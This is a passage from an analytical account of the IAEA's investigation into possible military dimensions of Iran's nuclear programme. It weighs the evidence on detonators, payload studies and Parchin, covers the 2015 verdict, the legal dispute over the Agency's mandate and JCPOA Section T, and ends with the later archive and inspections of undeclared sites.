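The second list should count for less than it would have if Iran had produced it first. By then Iran had had 17 months to look for better examples, and presumably knew which dates would fit. A large military could probably find six accidents with explosives from a given period without much difficulty. A ministry memo from 2000 that cited the accidents as the reason for the project would have been much better evidence, but the Agency did not mention receiving one. On the other hand, a careful liar would have made sure that the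 first list fitted. The officials who answered in 2014 may not have known why their predecessors had started the work. The Agency was not persuaded, and wrote in 2015 that Iran had still not explained what it appeared to have done between 2000 and 2003.

Iran's other explanation was more credible. Iran said its oil and gas industry had found around 2007 that it needed these detonators for cutting devices used deep in boreholes, and it showed the Agency the results of a few tests. According to Iran, the industry paused the project in 2008 because of the Agency's interest in the detonators, and began work on single detonators in 2013. The Agency judged this use "not inconsistent with specialized industry practices".

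The oil wells are a plausible explanation for the later tests, but not for the ones that worried the Agency most, because a need that arose in 2007 cannot explain work done in 2002. Iran could have developed the detonators for a weapon and later found a civilian use for them, as has happened with plenty of military technology.

By June 2014 the two sides were also arguing about whether the Agency should close the detonator question. According to IPS's *Iran's Atomic Chief Decries IAEA Failure to Close Detonator Probe* (2014), Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the Agency had agreed to close each issue once Iran provided the necessary information and the Agency accepted its explanation. Amano said he would give an assessment only "after a good understanding of the whole picture". The text of the agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check Salehi's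 claim.

Amano's approach is a sensible way to weigh evidence, because a detonator with a doubtful civilian explanation is more worrying if people in the same organization are designing a payload that needs one. But it also meant that Iran could not get any question closed until it had answered all of them, whereas under the 2007 work plan the Agency had closed six issues without waiting for the rest.

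In 2015 the Agency concluded that the detonators had "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", but acknowledged a "growing use" of such detonators for civilian and conventional military purposes. In 2011 it had said that such uses were few. Their growth makes a new detonator project less suspicious than it once was, but does not change how unusual such a project was in 2002.

### Setting off an explosive at many points

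A multipoint initiation system sets off an explosive charge in many places at once. Some nuclear weapons use one to compress the core evenly, and it has a few uses in conventional munitions. A member state told the Agency that Iran had access to a particular design. The Agency independently confirmed the design's existence and country of origin, and nuclear-weapon states said that some known nuclear devices used it.

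Iran's answers changed. In May 2008 it said it could not understand the subject and had done no such work. In 2015 it said it had had a conventional military need for the technology since the mid-1990s and had begun to put the project into operation in 2007. It showed the Agency several devices, including some that it had filled with explosives and fired. It still denied having worked on the arrangement that a nuclear weapon of the suspected type would use.

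These answers are hard to reconcile. Iran may have meant in 2008 to deny only the specific work described in the document the Agency had shown it, or it may have been protecting a conventional military secret. Either way, the earlier denial makes the later explanation less credible. The devices were real, and Iran offered less evidence than that on most other subjects. But Iran said that it had fired them only to see how well they performed, had never written a specification and had taken few measurements. That would be reasonable for a simple munition, but it left the Agency with little data to check what the devices were for.

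The Agency had information about a very different experiment, a large test in 2003 at a site called Marivan, for which Iran had allegedly used elaborate measuring equipment. The system was the same size as the payload in the missile documents. SIPRI (2015) found the allegation about Marivan fairly convincing. However, it faulted the Agency for never specifying which experiments Iran had allegedly planned for an explosives chamber at the Parchin military complex.

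Part of the case depended on interpretation. One member state's information referred to a "shock generator system". In the internal draft published by the Institute for Science and International Security, Agency experts wrote that they did not know exactly what this meant, but thought it was very likely a way of initiating an explosive charge. Two member states reported that Iran had experimented with a smaller version after 2003, in connection with non-nuclear applications. The Agency was still concerned, because the results could help improve a weapon. In 2015 it concluded that the technology was relevant to a nuclear device and to "a small number of alternative applications".

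### The foreign expert and the nanodiamonds

The Agency had strong indications that the foreign weapons expert who was in Iran from about 1996 had helped with the initiation system and the equipment for measuring its performance. *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) identifies him as reportedly Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Iran confirmed that he had been there but said he had worked on nanodiamonds, tiny diamond particles that manufacturers can make by setting off explosives in a closed vessel. An explosives specialist would be a natural hire for this work.

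The Agency met the expert and read his publications. A member state said he had spent much of his career using initiation technology in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, and the Agency reported that he had lectured in Iran on the physics of explosions. The Agency found that his publications were consistent with details of the alleged 2003 experiment and with features of the suspected chamber at Parchin.

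These checks showed that he could have helped with a weapon, but not that he did. Both explanations could be true, because he could have worked on both diamonds and detonation physics, and a government that wanted his weapons knowledge would have found diamonds a convenient reason to employ him. The matches with his publications are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Iranian engineers or a forger could have read the publications without his help. By the Agency's own dates, he had left Iran by about 2002, before the large experiment.

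Knowing whether Iran made any diamonds would have helped test this explanation. If Iran had built no plant and produced nothing after employing him for five or six years, the explanation would look like a cover story. A working plant would make it likely that his stated job was real, though not that it was his only one. The Agency did not say in 2011 or 2015 whether it had looked into this, and it reached no separate conclusion about him.

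### Research with no other known use

Two member states alleged that in 2008 and 2009 Iran modelled how the core of a nuclear device would behave when compressed, and how large the resulting explosion would be. The Agency had seen the models and the results. It wrote in 2011 that the application of such studies to anything other than a nuclear explosive was "unclear" to it.

Iran said that nobody in the country had ever done such studies. It could have claimed that they were for civil defence, as it had with the Physics Research Centre, but this would not have been very convincing, because people preparing for a nuclear attack need to know what a bomb does to a city much more than they need to model its core. Chin and Lincy complained that Iran had answered many of the Agency's questions with unexplained denials, and this was one of the most important. This denial left the Agency with no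 alternative purpose to investigate, and it had to decide whether the calculations were really Iranian.

The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. It said that information member states had supplied after 2011 was consistent with what it already had. It also called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented", which could mean that a few people were working without much support, or that the IAEA had seen only part of what they did.

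Everyone agreed that Iran had made the detonators, and the dispute was about why. Hardly anyone could dispute what the core calculations would be for, but the Agency's evidence that Iran had done them came largely from other governments. An activity that points clearly to weapons is therefore less decisive evidence than it looks if inspectors cannot confirm that it took place.

The Agency had a similar difficulty with the component that starts the chain reaction in a weapon. Member states said that Iran had made parts for one and might have tested them. Iran denied doing any practical or theoretical work on it, and in October 2015 showed inspectors an institution where it said researchers generated neutrons in another way, to develop and test detectors. Such research is legitimate, but a country can do it and still be working on another kind of neutron source. The Agency had already judged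 one of its indicators in this area "weaker than previously considered". It gave no conclusion on the subject in 2015 and returned to it in May 2025, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

Some evidence also suggested that Iran had prepared for a nuclear test. One government said that Iran had tried firing its detonators from a long distance, as it would need to do with a device down a deep shaft. This might have had an innocent explanation, because oil companies also fire detonators deep underground, although Iran said its oil industry's interest began several years later. A document in Farsi about the safety and logistics of a nuclear test is much harder to explain in this way. A second government told the Agency that the arrangements in it mirrored those used by nuclear-weapon states.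 The Agency had nothing to add on this in 2015.

### Ruling out other payloads

Iran denied having done the engineering studies on the missile payload, and dismissed the material on the firing system as "an animation game". The Agency therefore drew up the innocent explanations itself. It listed what the missile could have been meant to carry and checked which of these payloads fitted the design in the alleged studies documentation. It presented the results to member states in February 2008 and published them as a table in 2011.

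The table covers six possible payloads: biological agents, chemical agents, conventional high explosive, a device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, a satellite and a nuclear device. The Agency graded each payload as likely, possible, unlikely or impossible against six features of the design, and then against the design as a whole. According to The Washington Times (2011), the Agency judged every feature "likely" for a nuclear device.

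The Agency published the grades without giving a reason for each one. The reasons below are therefore reconstructions, most of them fairly easy to make.

| Feature of the design | How it helps to distinguish the payloads |
|---|---|
| Weight and size | Not much, since several kinds of payload could fit |
| High-voltage generator | A satellite has no need for a detonator supply, and a simple warhead can use ordinary detonators |
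| Explosion in the air at a particular height | The wrong height wastes a conventional, chemical or biological weapon, and a satellite should not explode at all |
| Several detonators | A simple explosive charge usually needs fewer |
| No way to release the payload, and no antennas | A satellite has to leave the missile and communicate, and chemical or biological agents have to be able to escape |
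| Deep shaft in a sketch of a test | Countries have tested nuclear devices underground, but would have little reason to test the other payloads there |

The height of the explosion ruled out the most alternatives. According to a diplomat's unofficial notes on the 2008 briefing, described in Iran Nuclear Watch's *ISIS Publishes IAEA Nuclear Briefing Notes* (2008), the IAEA said that the height excluded conventional explosives and chemical and biological charges. In the 2011 annex, the Agency likewise wrote that it could rule out any non-nuclear payload that might be designed to explode in the air, such as a chemical weapon.

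An electromagnetic pulse device is harder to rule out, because it might also explode in the air and use high voltage and several detonators. The shaft counts against this explanation, and so does the lack of antennas, since many non-nuclear designs need an antenna to send out the pulse.

Comparing the payloads side by side was a sound method with some weaknesses. The generator and the detonators are parts of the same firing system, so they should not count as two separate pieces of evidence. The comparison also can't identify the right payload unless it is on the list, and the Agency left out a radiological weapon, which would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, although the shaft would be hard to explain for that too. The Agency's experts were more cautious in the internal draft, which called the payload "quite likely to be nuclear".

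The bigger problem is that every feature came from documents that Iran called forgeries. The Agency did the assessment with experts from countries other than those that had supplied the information. This was a sensible check on whether the Agency had understood the design, but it was no check on whether the design was Iranian. The probability that Iran was working on a nuclear payload therefore depends on two questions:

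P(nuclear) = P(nuclear | genuine) × P(genuine) + P(nuclear | false) × P(false)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance the documents are genuine, that the Agency's table makes a nuclear payload 95% likely if they are, and that the other evidence makes one only 20% likely if they are not. The overall probability of a nuclear payload is then about 73%. Ruling out every alternative in the table with certainty would raise it only to 76%. Evidence that raised the chance of the documents being genuine to 90% would instead raise it to about 88%. At that point the Agency had more to gain from checking the documents than from analysing the design further.

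The documents' good fit with a nuclear device does not prove that they are genuine, because a forger would have aimed for that fit. A forger with real papers about a conventional warhead might have needed to change only a few details, such as the height of the explosion and the sketch of the shaft, so the Agency would have needed separate evidence for those details.

The outdated nose cone in the drawings provides a test of the documents' authenticity that does not depend on what the payload was. IPS's *Iran Laptop Papers Showed the Wrong Missile Warhead* (2010) also gives a reason why a forger might have chosen the older missile. Iran had announced in 2001 that this missile was in serial production, and in July 2003 that it was operational. Heinonen conceded that the payload team would have needed basic data from the missile programme, which makes it harder to argue that the team did not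 know about the new design.

If the missile documents are false, the table shows only that somebody knew how to draw a plausible nuclear warhead. The detonators, the initiation devices that Iran displayed in 2015 and the foreign expert's stay would still be real, but each has another possible explanation, and without the payload they would no longer look like parts of one weapon. The allegation about core calculations would also remain, based on other governments' claims. The IAEA's 2015 assessment did not repeat the analysis that ruled out other payloads. Apart from the workshop visits, the agency reported no new information about the payload, and it had none about the firing system.

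## Iran: the 2015 verdict and the dispute over the Agency's authority

The Agency had to finish its 2015 assessment by a fixed date because a much larger agreement depended on it. Earlier attempts to settle the questions in the 2011 annex had mostly failed. Iran and the Agency held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 without result. In November 2013 they signed a Framework for Cooperation, under which they agreed on eighteen practical measures. Iran carried out all fifteen that concerned its declared nuclear programme by the end of 2014, but by July 2015 it had completed only one of the three on possible military dimensions.

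On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the European Union and six powers: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. On the same day Amano and Salehi signed a much shorter agreement between the Agency and Iran, the IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015). They aimed to resolve everything in the annex by the end of the year.

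| Date in 2015 | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Iran gave the Agency written explanations and documents |
| 8 September | The Agency sent Iran its questions, a week before the deadline |
| 15 September to 15 October | Experts met in Iran, and the Agency visited sites |
| 24 November | The two sides held a final technical meeting in Vienna |
| 2 December | Amano sent the Board his assessment, which was due by 15 December |
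| 15 December | The Board voted |

Iran had to supply explanations and attend meetings by these dates, but the explanations did not have to satisfy anyone. The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the nuclear deal and attached its text to resolution 2231. In that text the six powers promised that after the assessment they would submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue". The Board could formally refuse, but all six powers had seats on it, so Iran knew before it answered any questions that the Board's most influential members planned to close the issue. A confession would have gained Iran very little and might have made the issue harder to close. Chin and Lincy likewise thought Iran may have cooperated so little because the deal did not depend on the Agency's conclusions.

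### The twelve verdicts

The Agency assessed each of the annex's twelve areas separately. Its wording varied a great deal in strength.

| Strength of wording | Area | What the Agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Activity established | Management of the work | Before the end of 2003 Iran had a structure "suitable for the coordination" of relevant activities |
| Activity established | Computer modelling | Iran modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 |
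| Technology with relevant characteristics | Detonators | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing use elsewhere |
| Technology with relevant characteristics | Multipoint initiation | Relevant to a nuclear device and a few other applications |
| No indications found | Nuclear material | No undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly declared |
| No indications found | Nuclear components | No work directly traceable to designs from the clandestine supply network |
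| Nothing new received | Procurement | No conclusion |
| Nothing new received | Preparing a nuclear test | No conclusion |
| Nothing new received | Missile payload | Two of the workshops exist |
| Nothing new received | Firing system for the payload | No conclusion |
| Iran's explanation contradicted | Explosive tests at Parchin | The evidence does not support Iran's account of the building |
| No verdict | Component that starts the chain reaction | No conclusion |

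The 2011 allegations stood unchanged in the four areas where the Agency had received nothing new, so Iran was not cleared of them. These areas include the missile payload and its firing system, on which much of the case depended.

The finding on nuclear material was the best checked. The Agency had suspected that a mine called Gchine supplied uranium for secret work between 2000 and 2003. Inspectors visited in 2014, and the Agency concluded that the mine could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. That year it also reassessed the uranium missing from the Tehran laboratory's accounts and decided that the gap was within normal measurement error. It could not rule out a small secret stock, though. Member states had said that the AMAD Plan had some uranium metal available but never used it, and the Agency judged that any such quantity would be too small to show up in the accounts.

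On components, the Agency reported only that it had found nothing it could trace to one particular set of designs. This leaves open whether Iran did similar work from its own designs. In September 2015, Iran said it had done no metalwork specifically for nuclear devices, and declined to discuss similar work for other purposes.

The Agency then gave an overall assessment. Before the end of 2003 Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device "as a coordinated effort", and some activities took place later. None of this went beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain relevant skills and capabilities. The Agency had "no credible indications" of relevant activities after 2009, nor of any diversion of nuclear material connected with the possible military dimensions. (An archive that Israel seized in 2018 later made it possible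 to check parts of this.)

Amano told the Board that the assessment gave "clear answers" about whether Iran had done such work and whether it was still doing it, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015). The answer about the past is fairly clear. The answer about the present depends on how likely the Agency was to notice work that had continued:

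new odds = old odds × P(no indications | work continued) ÷ P(no indications | work stopped)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial odds of continued work were 1 to 4, and that the Agency would almost certainly find no credible indications if the work had stopped. If the Agency had a 50% chance of missing continued work, finding nothing would lower the odds to about 1 to 8. If it had a 90% chance of missing the work, the odds would stay at roughly 1 to 4. The chance of missing a large explosives programme is probably closer to 50%, and the chance of missing a few people working on computers is probably closer to 90%.

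Governments and analysts each read the assessment as supporting their own view. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* (2015) describes it as a determination that Iran had pursued a nuclear weapons programme, a phrase the Agency had avoided in its findings. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, said the Agency had admitted that Iran never left its peaceful path. The speaker of Iran's parliament, Ali Larijani, kept closer to the text when he accepted that the Agency was now reporting "some research", and he said that every member had a right to do such research.

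### The building at Parchin

Member states had told the Agency that in 2000 Iran installed a large cylindrical chamber at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and then put up a building around it. They alleged that the chamber was meant to contain explosive tests useful for designing a nuclear weapon, and that Iran used the building until late 2003.

Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and found nothing relevant. According to the 2011 annex, they chose which areas to visit from the satellite images they had at the time, and none of those areas included this building. The visits were therefore almost no evidence about the building, though Iran could fairly say that it had already opened Parchin to inspectors.

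The Agency asked to see the building in February 2012, but inspectors did not get in until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images appeared to show that Iran had covered the building, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and removed part of the roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Iran also demolished five other structures nearby and scraped and relandscaped the ground over a wide area. So much work after a request to inspect the building is hard to explain as coincidence, although armies do renovate old buildings. Iran probably had something to hide there, but it could have been a conventional military secret.

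Under the road-map, a separate arrangement between Iran and the Agency provided for a visual inspection of Parchin and for environmental samples, which are wipes of dust and residue that laboratories test for traces of past activity. On 20 September 2015 Amano and the head of the safeguards department went inside. They saw no chamber, but noticed an unusually shaped floor, a ventilation system that looked incomplete and signs of recent refurbishment.

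Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories did not find the explosive compounds or ingredients that long-term storage would be expected to leave. They did find two particles of processed natural uranium, which the Agency considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. In October Iran produced an aerial photograph to dispute the Agency's satellite images. The Agency obtained new images from several sources, which supported the earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000.

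The Agency concluded that its evidence "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building" and that the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there. It did not conclude that Iran had carried out the alleged tests.

The samples are weaker evidence against Iran's account than they first appear, because a renovation thorough enough to remove traces of explosive tests could also have removed traces of stored chemicals. The images are better evidence, since a storage building would not obviously need a large cylinder, but they cannot show what anyone did inside it.

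Even a complete refutation of the storage story would leave more than one possibility. Suppose an analyst started with a 40% chance that the building was for nuclear weapons tests, 30% that it was for some other explosives work and 30% that it was for storage. Ruling out storage gives:

P(weapons tests | not storage) = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 57%

The chance of weapons tests rises, but the chance of other explosives work also rises, from 30% to 43%, because conventional weapons researchers and nanodiamond manufacturers set off explosives too. The foreign expert's stated business in Iran was making nanodiamonds. Iran gave neither explanation for this building.

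This calculation assumes that Iran was equally likely to invent the storage story whichever secret it was protecting, which may be too generous to Iran. When the Agency asked about explosives models, Iran openly refused to discuss them because they had conventional military uses. If the Parchin building had held an ordinary military secret, Iran could have refused on the same grounds. The storage story, if it was false, is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of weapons tests than the calculation implies, though still far from proof.

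### Why the Board closed the item

On 15 December 2015 the Board unanimously adopted the resolution that the six powers had promised. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Work* (2015) contains the text. In the resolution, the Board "notes" the assessment without endorsing it or adding findings of its own. It also notes that Iran and the Agency had completed the road-map's activities on schedule, and that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board's stated reason for closing the item was therefore that the agreed process had ended. The Board also decided to terminate twelve earlier resolutions on Iran, including the non-compliance finding of September 2005, once Iran had taken the first steps the nuclear deal required.

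The practical reason was that Iran would not carry out the deal unless the file was closed. Chin and Lincy quote the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, who said in November that there was "no possibility" of implementing the deal otherwise.

Supporters argued that there was little more to learn. The Arms Control Association thought Iran would never confess after decades of denial, and that the Agency was unlikely to settle every detail of work done more than ten years earlier. US officials pointed out that the assessment matched what they already believed, and that inspectors could still investigate any new evidence of weapons work. Inspectors would also have better access, because the deal required Iran to apply the Additional Protocol. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, added that the deal's monitoring did not depend on an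 admission, because it was designed on the assumption that Iran could already build a weapon if it chose to.

The critics thought the Agency still had questions when its time ran out. Chin and Lincy objected that for most of the twelve areas it had repeated its 2011 evidence, leaving Iran's intentions and the extent of its capability unclear. David Albright and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security wrote that Iran's work was probably "far more extensive" than the Agency had described, and that the investigation "cannot be closed". Their comments appear in The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* (2015). They also objected to counting denials as cooperation.

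The two sides mostly agreed about what Iran had done before 2004 but disagreed about whether inspectors needed a full account of it to monitor Iran afterwards. Inspectors mostly did not need one to monitor enrichment, because they could count centrifuges and measure uranium whatever had happened in 2003. The critics had a better case on weaponization, because an inspector who does not know which people, workshops and equipment belonged to the old programme will find it harder to notice when someone starts using them again. Closing the file also showed other governments that a state could get an investigation closed even after obstructing it for years and demolishing buildings at a site the Agency had asked to see. But the six powers would probably have lost the limits on enrichment if the file had stayed open, and Iran had given no sign that it would answer more fully if they waited.

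### Did the Agency have the authority to ask?

Some lawyers thought the Agency should never have started the investigation. The law professor Daniel Joyner argued in *Iran's Nuclear Program and the Legal Mandate of the IAEA* (2011) that the Agency has no mandate to examine warhead work that does not directly involve nuclear material. Iran's safeguards agreement applies safeguards to nuclear material "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that it is not diverted to nuclear explosives. Joyner thought this explained why the 2011 report was vague. No rule in the agreement covers detonators or computer models, so the Agency could express "concern" about them but could not find a breach.

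Joyner also rejected Foster's view that an activity's purpose can show a violation of the NPT. A 1965 Soviet draft of the treaty would have forbidden states without nuclear weapons to "prepare for the manufacture" of them, but the final version forbids only manufacture. Joyner inferred that the drafters deliberately left out preparation. He added that evidence of weapons research will almost always fit hedging at least as well as a plan to build a bomb, and that Japan and Germany have comparable knowledge without attracting similar attention.

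The point about hedging is fair, but the Agency had not claimed that Iran had decided to build a weapon. The drafting history is less decisive than Joyner suggests, because it also includes the explanation of "manufacture" that US negotiators gave other governments before the signing. The comparison with Japan and Germany leaves out the evidence that made the Agency suspicious, which pointed to undeclared nuclear work and to military bodies running related projects in secret.

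Joyner went further in a blog post, Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012). He argued that Iran's agreement allowed the Agency to check only that declared material stayed in peaceful use, not whether Iran's declaration was complete. The Agency had cited the record of a March 1995 meeting as an example of the Board confirming the Agency's duty to check completeness. Joyner checked the record and found that the passage was a summing-up read out by the chairman. The Board took no vote on it, and delegates from the Philippines, Brazil and China voiced reservations. Brazil's delegate noted the director general's assurance that accepting the proposals would not mean endorsing the secretariat's legal interpretations.

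This weakens the Agency's example, but the Agency cited several others. The Board also often decides by consensus, so the lack of a vote does not settle what its members accepted. The wording of the safeguards agreement is a stronger argument for the Agency. Christopher Ford (2012), in *IAEA Legal Standards*, pointed out that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in Iran's peaceful activities, which implies a right to ask whether Iran has left any out. Joyner (2012) replied that Ford had omitted the phrase "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement", which limits the Agency to the procedures that Iran accepted. The phrase does limit how inspectors may look, for instance by restricting where they can go. It is much harder to read as limiting them to what a state declares, because a state could then escape safeguards on any material by hiding it.

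Completeness alone does not give the Agency authority over weapons work that uses no nuclear material. Andreas Persbo, a verification specialist who took part in the same exchange as Ford, argued that signs of weapons work also indicate that a state may be misusing nuclear material. If a state is designing a warhead, inspectors have more reason to look for hidden uranium. This justifies reading documents about missile payloads and asking about them. It gives less support to a separate verdict that Iran modelled a nuclear device, particularly once the Agency had found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle.

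In *Understanding the IAEA's Mandate in Iran*, Heinonen, Albright and Kittrie (2012) called the arguments against the Agency's mandate "patently false" and dangerous. Joyner complained that much of their reply merely described the Agency's past practice. Past practice can help interpret a treaty, but mainly where it shows that the parties agree, and Iran had objected to this investigation for years.

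For Iran, the Security Council had made much of this argument less important. The Council reaffirmed in resolution 1929 of June 2010 that Iran had to cooperate fully on all outstanding issues, especially the possible military dimensions, and to give the Agency access without delay to the sites, equipment, people and documents it requested. Joyner, discussing the earlier resolution 1737 of 2006, maintained that the Council can place duties on a state without enlarging the Agency's own powers. If that is right, Iran's refusals could breach a Council resolution without breaching its safeguards agreement, but Iran would still have had to answer the Agency. The dispute matters more for a country about which the Council has passed no such resolution.

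### Section T

The 2015 deal handled the problem of purpose differently. Section T of its first annex listed four kinds of work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive device, and Iran agreed not to do them.

Two of the bans were absolute. Iran could not use or develop computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, or work on explosively driven versions of the component that starts the chain reaction. The other two covered multipoint detonation systems and certain cameras for recording explosions, if they were suitable for developing a nuclear device. Iran could have this equipment, which has more innocent uses, only if the Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, approved it for non-nuclear purposes and it was open to monitoring.

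In the dispute over multipoint initiation, the Agency had found the technology and then spent years asking what it was for. Under Section T, Iran would instead have to explain the purpose before starting, and work without approval would be a breach whatever the reason for it. As the Arms Control Association put it, Iran could no longer defend such activities by claiming a civilian or conventional military purpose.

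Inspectors applying Section T still had to consider purpose to some extent. They had to judge whether a detonation system was "suitable" for a nuclear device, although that is a technical question and much easier to answer than what a government wants. The ban on models that "simulate nuclear explosive devices" is harder to apply, because researchers can use similar software for conventional explosives. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* alleges that Iran did forbidden modelling after 2016, and notes that cover stories for such work are often hard to see through. Section T also left out single fast-acting detonators, so the argument over Iran's accident lists could have happened again.

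The parties soon disagreed about who should check compliance. Section T does not mention the Agency, and Russia argued that the Agency therefore had no authority over it, according to a 2017 Reuters report in Business Recorder. Amano disagreed but admitted that "our tools are limited". He said that Iran had promised declarations or access elsewhere in the deal, but that he saw no such promise in Section T.

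Jarrett Blanc replied in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017) that, under other parts of the deal, the Agency was to verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments. He reported that the Agency thought it could do 90% to 95% of the work under the Additional Protocol. For the rest, it could use the deal's access procedure, which took up to 24 days. Iran and the Agency had 14 days from a request for access to resolve a concern about an undeclared site. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran then had three days to comply. Twenty-four days would be too short to hide most traces of uranium, but a team could delete a computer model in minutes.

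Agency officials wanted Iran to declare any past work and existing equipment that Section T covered, to give inspectors a baseline, and wanted the parties to agree on exact technical specifications for the equipment. Blanc doubted that an Iranian declaration would be honest, and thought that exact specifications might in effect permit Iran to work just below each limit. He preferred to judge each case in context. That would make evasion harder but would also bring back some of the arguments about purpose that Section T was meant to avoid.

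Section T had no expiry date, but the arrangements around it collapsed. The United States left the deal in May 2018. When Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, the Agency lost the tool it had expected to use for nearly all of the checking. In 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* describes the law as freezing inspectors' access even to declared nuclear sites. That September Britain, France and Germany used the deal's "snapback" procedure to restore the earlier Security Council resolutions, including resolution 1929. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move, and in October Iran declared the deal over.

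The NPT has no provision like Section T that could take its place. The parties to the 2015 deal had called Iran's commitments voluntary and agreed that they set no precedent for any other state. An inspector who found a multipoint detonation system in Iran today would again have to work out what it was for.

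## Iran: what the archive and the undeclared sites showed about the earlier verdict

When the Agency gave its 2015 verdict, most of its evidence about the AMAD Plan came from papers that Iran called forgeries. In early 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a much larger collection, about 55,000 pages and a similar number of computer files. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of it on 30 April and said the AMAD Plan had aimed to produce five warheads. Iran said these files were fake too. On 1 May the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 conclusions and added that it evaluates all relevant information but does not discuss it in public.

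A team from Harvard's Belfer Center examined samples of the archive in Israel in January 2019. It concluded that senior Iranian officials had decided in the late 1990s to make nuclear weapons and test one underground, and that the work had got further than outsiders had realized. The team also said the archive did not settle what Iran had planned after the 2003 halt. David Albright and Sarah Burkhard drew on the archive for their 2021 book, *Iran's Perilous Pursuit of Nuclear Weapons*.

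The files are more direct evidence of Iran's aims than a detonator is. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2019), a Washington institute that favours a hard line on Iran, used them to describe "Project Midan", a plan for an underground nuclear test. The project's staff had identified five possible test sites and were working on ways to measure the size of the explosion. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, add that Iran began the enrichment plant at Fordow under the AMAD Plan, to make uranium for weapons. A government that only wanted the option of building a weapon might study warheads, but it would have less reason to look for somewhere to test one. If the files are genuine, they are strong evidence that the programme's managers were aiming at a weapon, but weaker evidence that Iran's leaders had irrevocably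 committed themselves, since the leaders stopped the programme in 2003.

Israel is Iran's adversary and wanted the 2015 nuclear deal to end. It also chose which samples the Belfer team saw, and a selection of genuine documents can still mislead. The archive's agreement with the alleged studies documentation proves little, because Porter had argued that Israel was behind those papers too. The best test was to inspect the places the files described.

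### The four sites

From 2019 the IAEA questioned Iran about four undeclared sites. In November 2024 its Board asked for a comprehensive assessment, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). Iran answered in a long note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

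| Site | What the Agency concluded | Uranium particles | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Iran made and tested the component that starts the chain reaction | No samples, because Iran had cleared the site too thoroughly | No nuclear work there |
| Marivan | Iran carried out explosive tests in 2003 and prepared for others that might have used nuclear material | Depleted uranium | Disposal of old munitions at a former mine |
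| Varamin | A pilot plant processed and converted uranium from 1999 to 2003 | Natural uranium | Extraction of sodium sulphate, and sabotage |
| Turquzabad | Iran stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018 | Natural and low-enriched uranium | A storage and scrap yard, and sabotage |

The IAEA located Marivan and Varamin by comparing photographs taken on the ground with commercial satellite images, helped at Marivan by the outline of the mountains. Iran refused access to both sites in January 2020 but agreed that August, and inspectors found particles of processed uranium at each. A forger could have photographed real buildings, and the same was true of the workshops that inspectors visited in 2015. It would have been much harder for a forger to pick buildings where inspectors would later find uranium, unless somebody also planted the uranium.

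The Agency checked several of Iran's explanations. Iran suggested that a machine from its declared uranium plants had ended up as scrap at Turquzabad, but the particles found there lacked impurities common at the plant that had supposedly sold it. This was a good test because the result could have supported Iran. At Varamin, neither the samples nor the satellite images supported Iran's claim that sodium sulphate had been extracted there. Iran correctly replied that a failure to find traces does not prove that nobody extracted the chemical, but sales records would have been a better answer.

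The Agency's objection to Iran's account of Marivan was weaker. Iran said a bunker there had sheltered bomb disposal crews. The Agency called this technically not credible because crews at a large outdoor range only need to stand far enough away, but armies sometimes build more protection than they need. Iran also suggested that the depleted uranium came from another country's mining operations there in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2023 the Agency told the Board that the matter was "no longer outstanding at this stage", meaning that it had no more questions, not that Iran had resolved it.

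### Could somebody have planted the uranium?

On 28 May 2025, three days before the report came out, Iran told the IAEA that a secret network of Iranians and foreigners had probably contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad to discredit Iran. As evidence, it provided official documents in Persian, material from Western media and printouts of two emails. The IAEA considered the allegation unsubstantiated.

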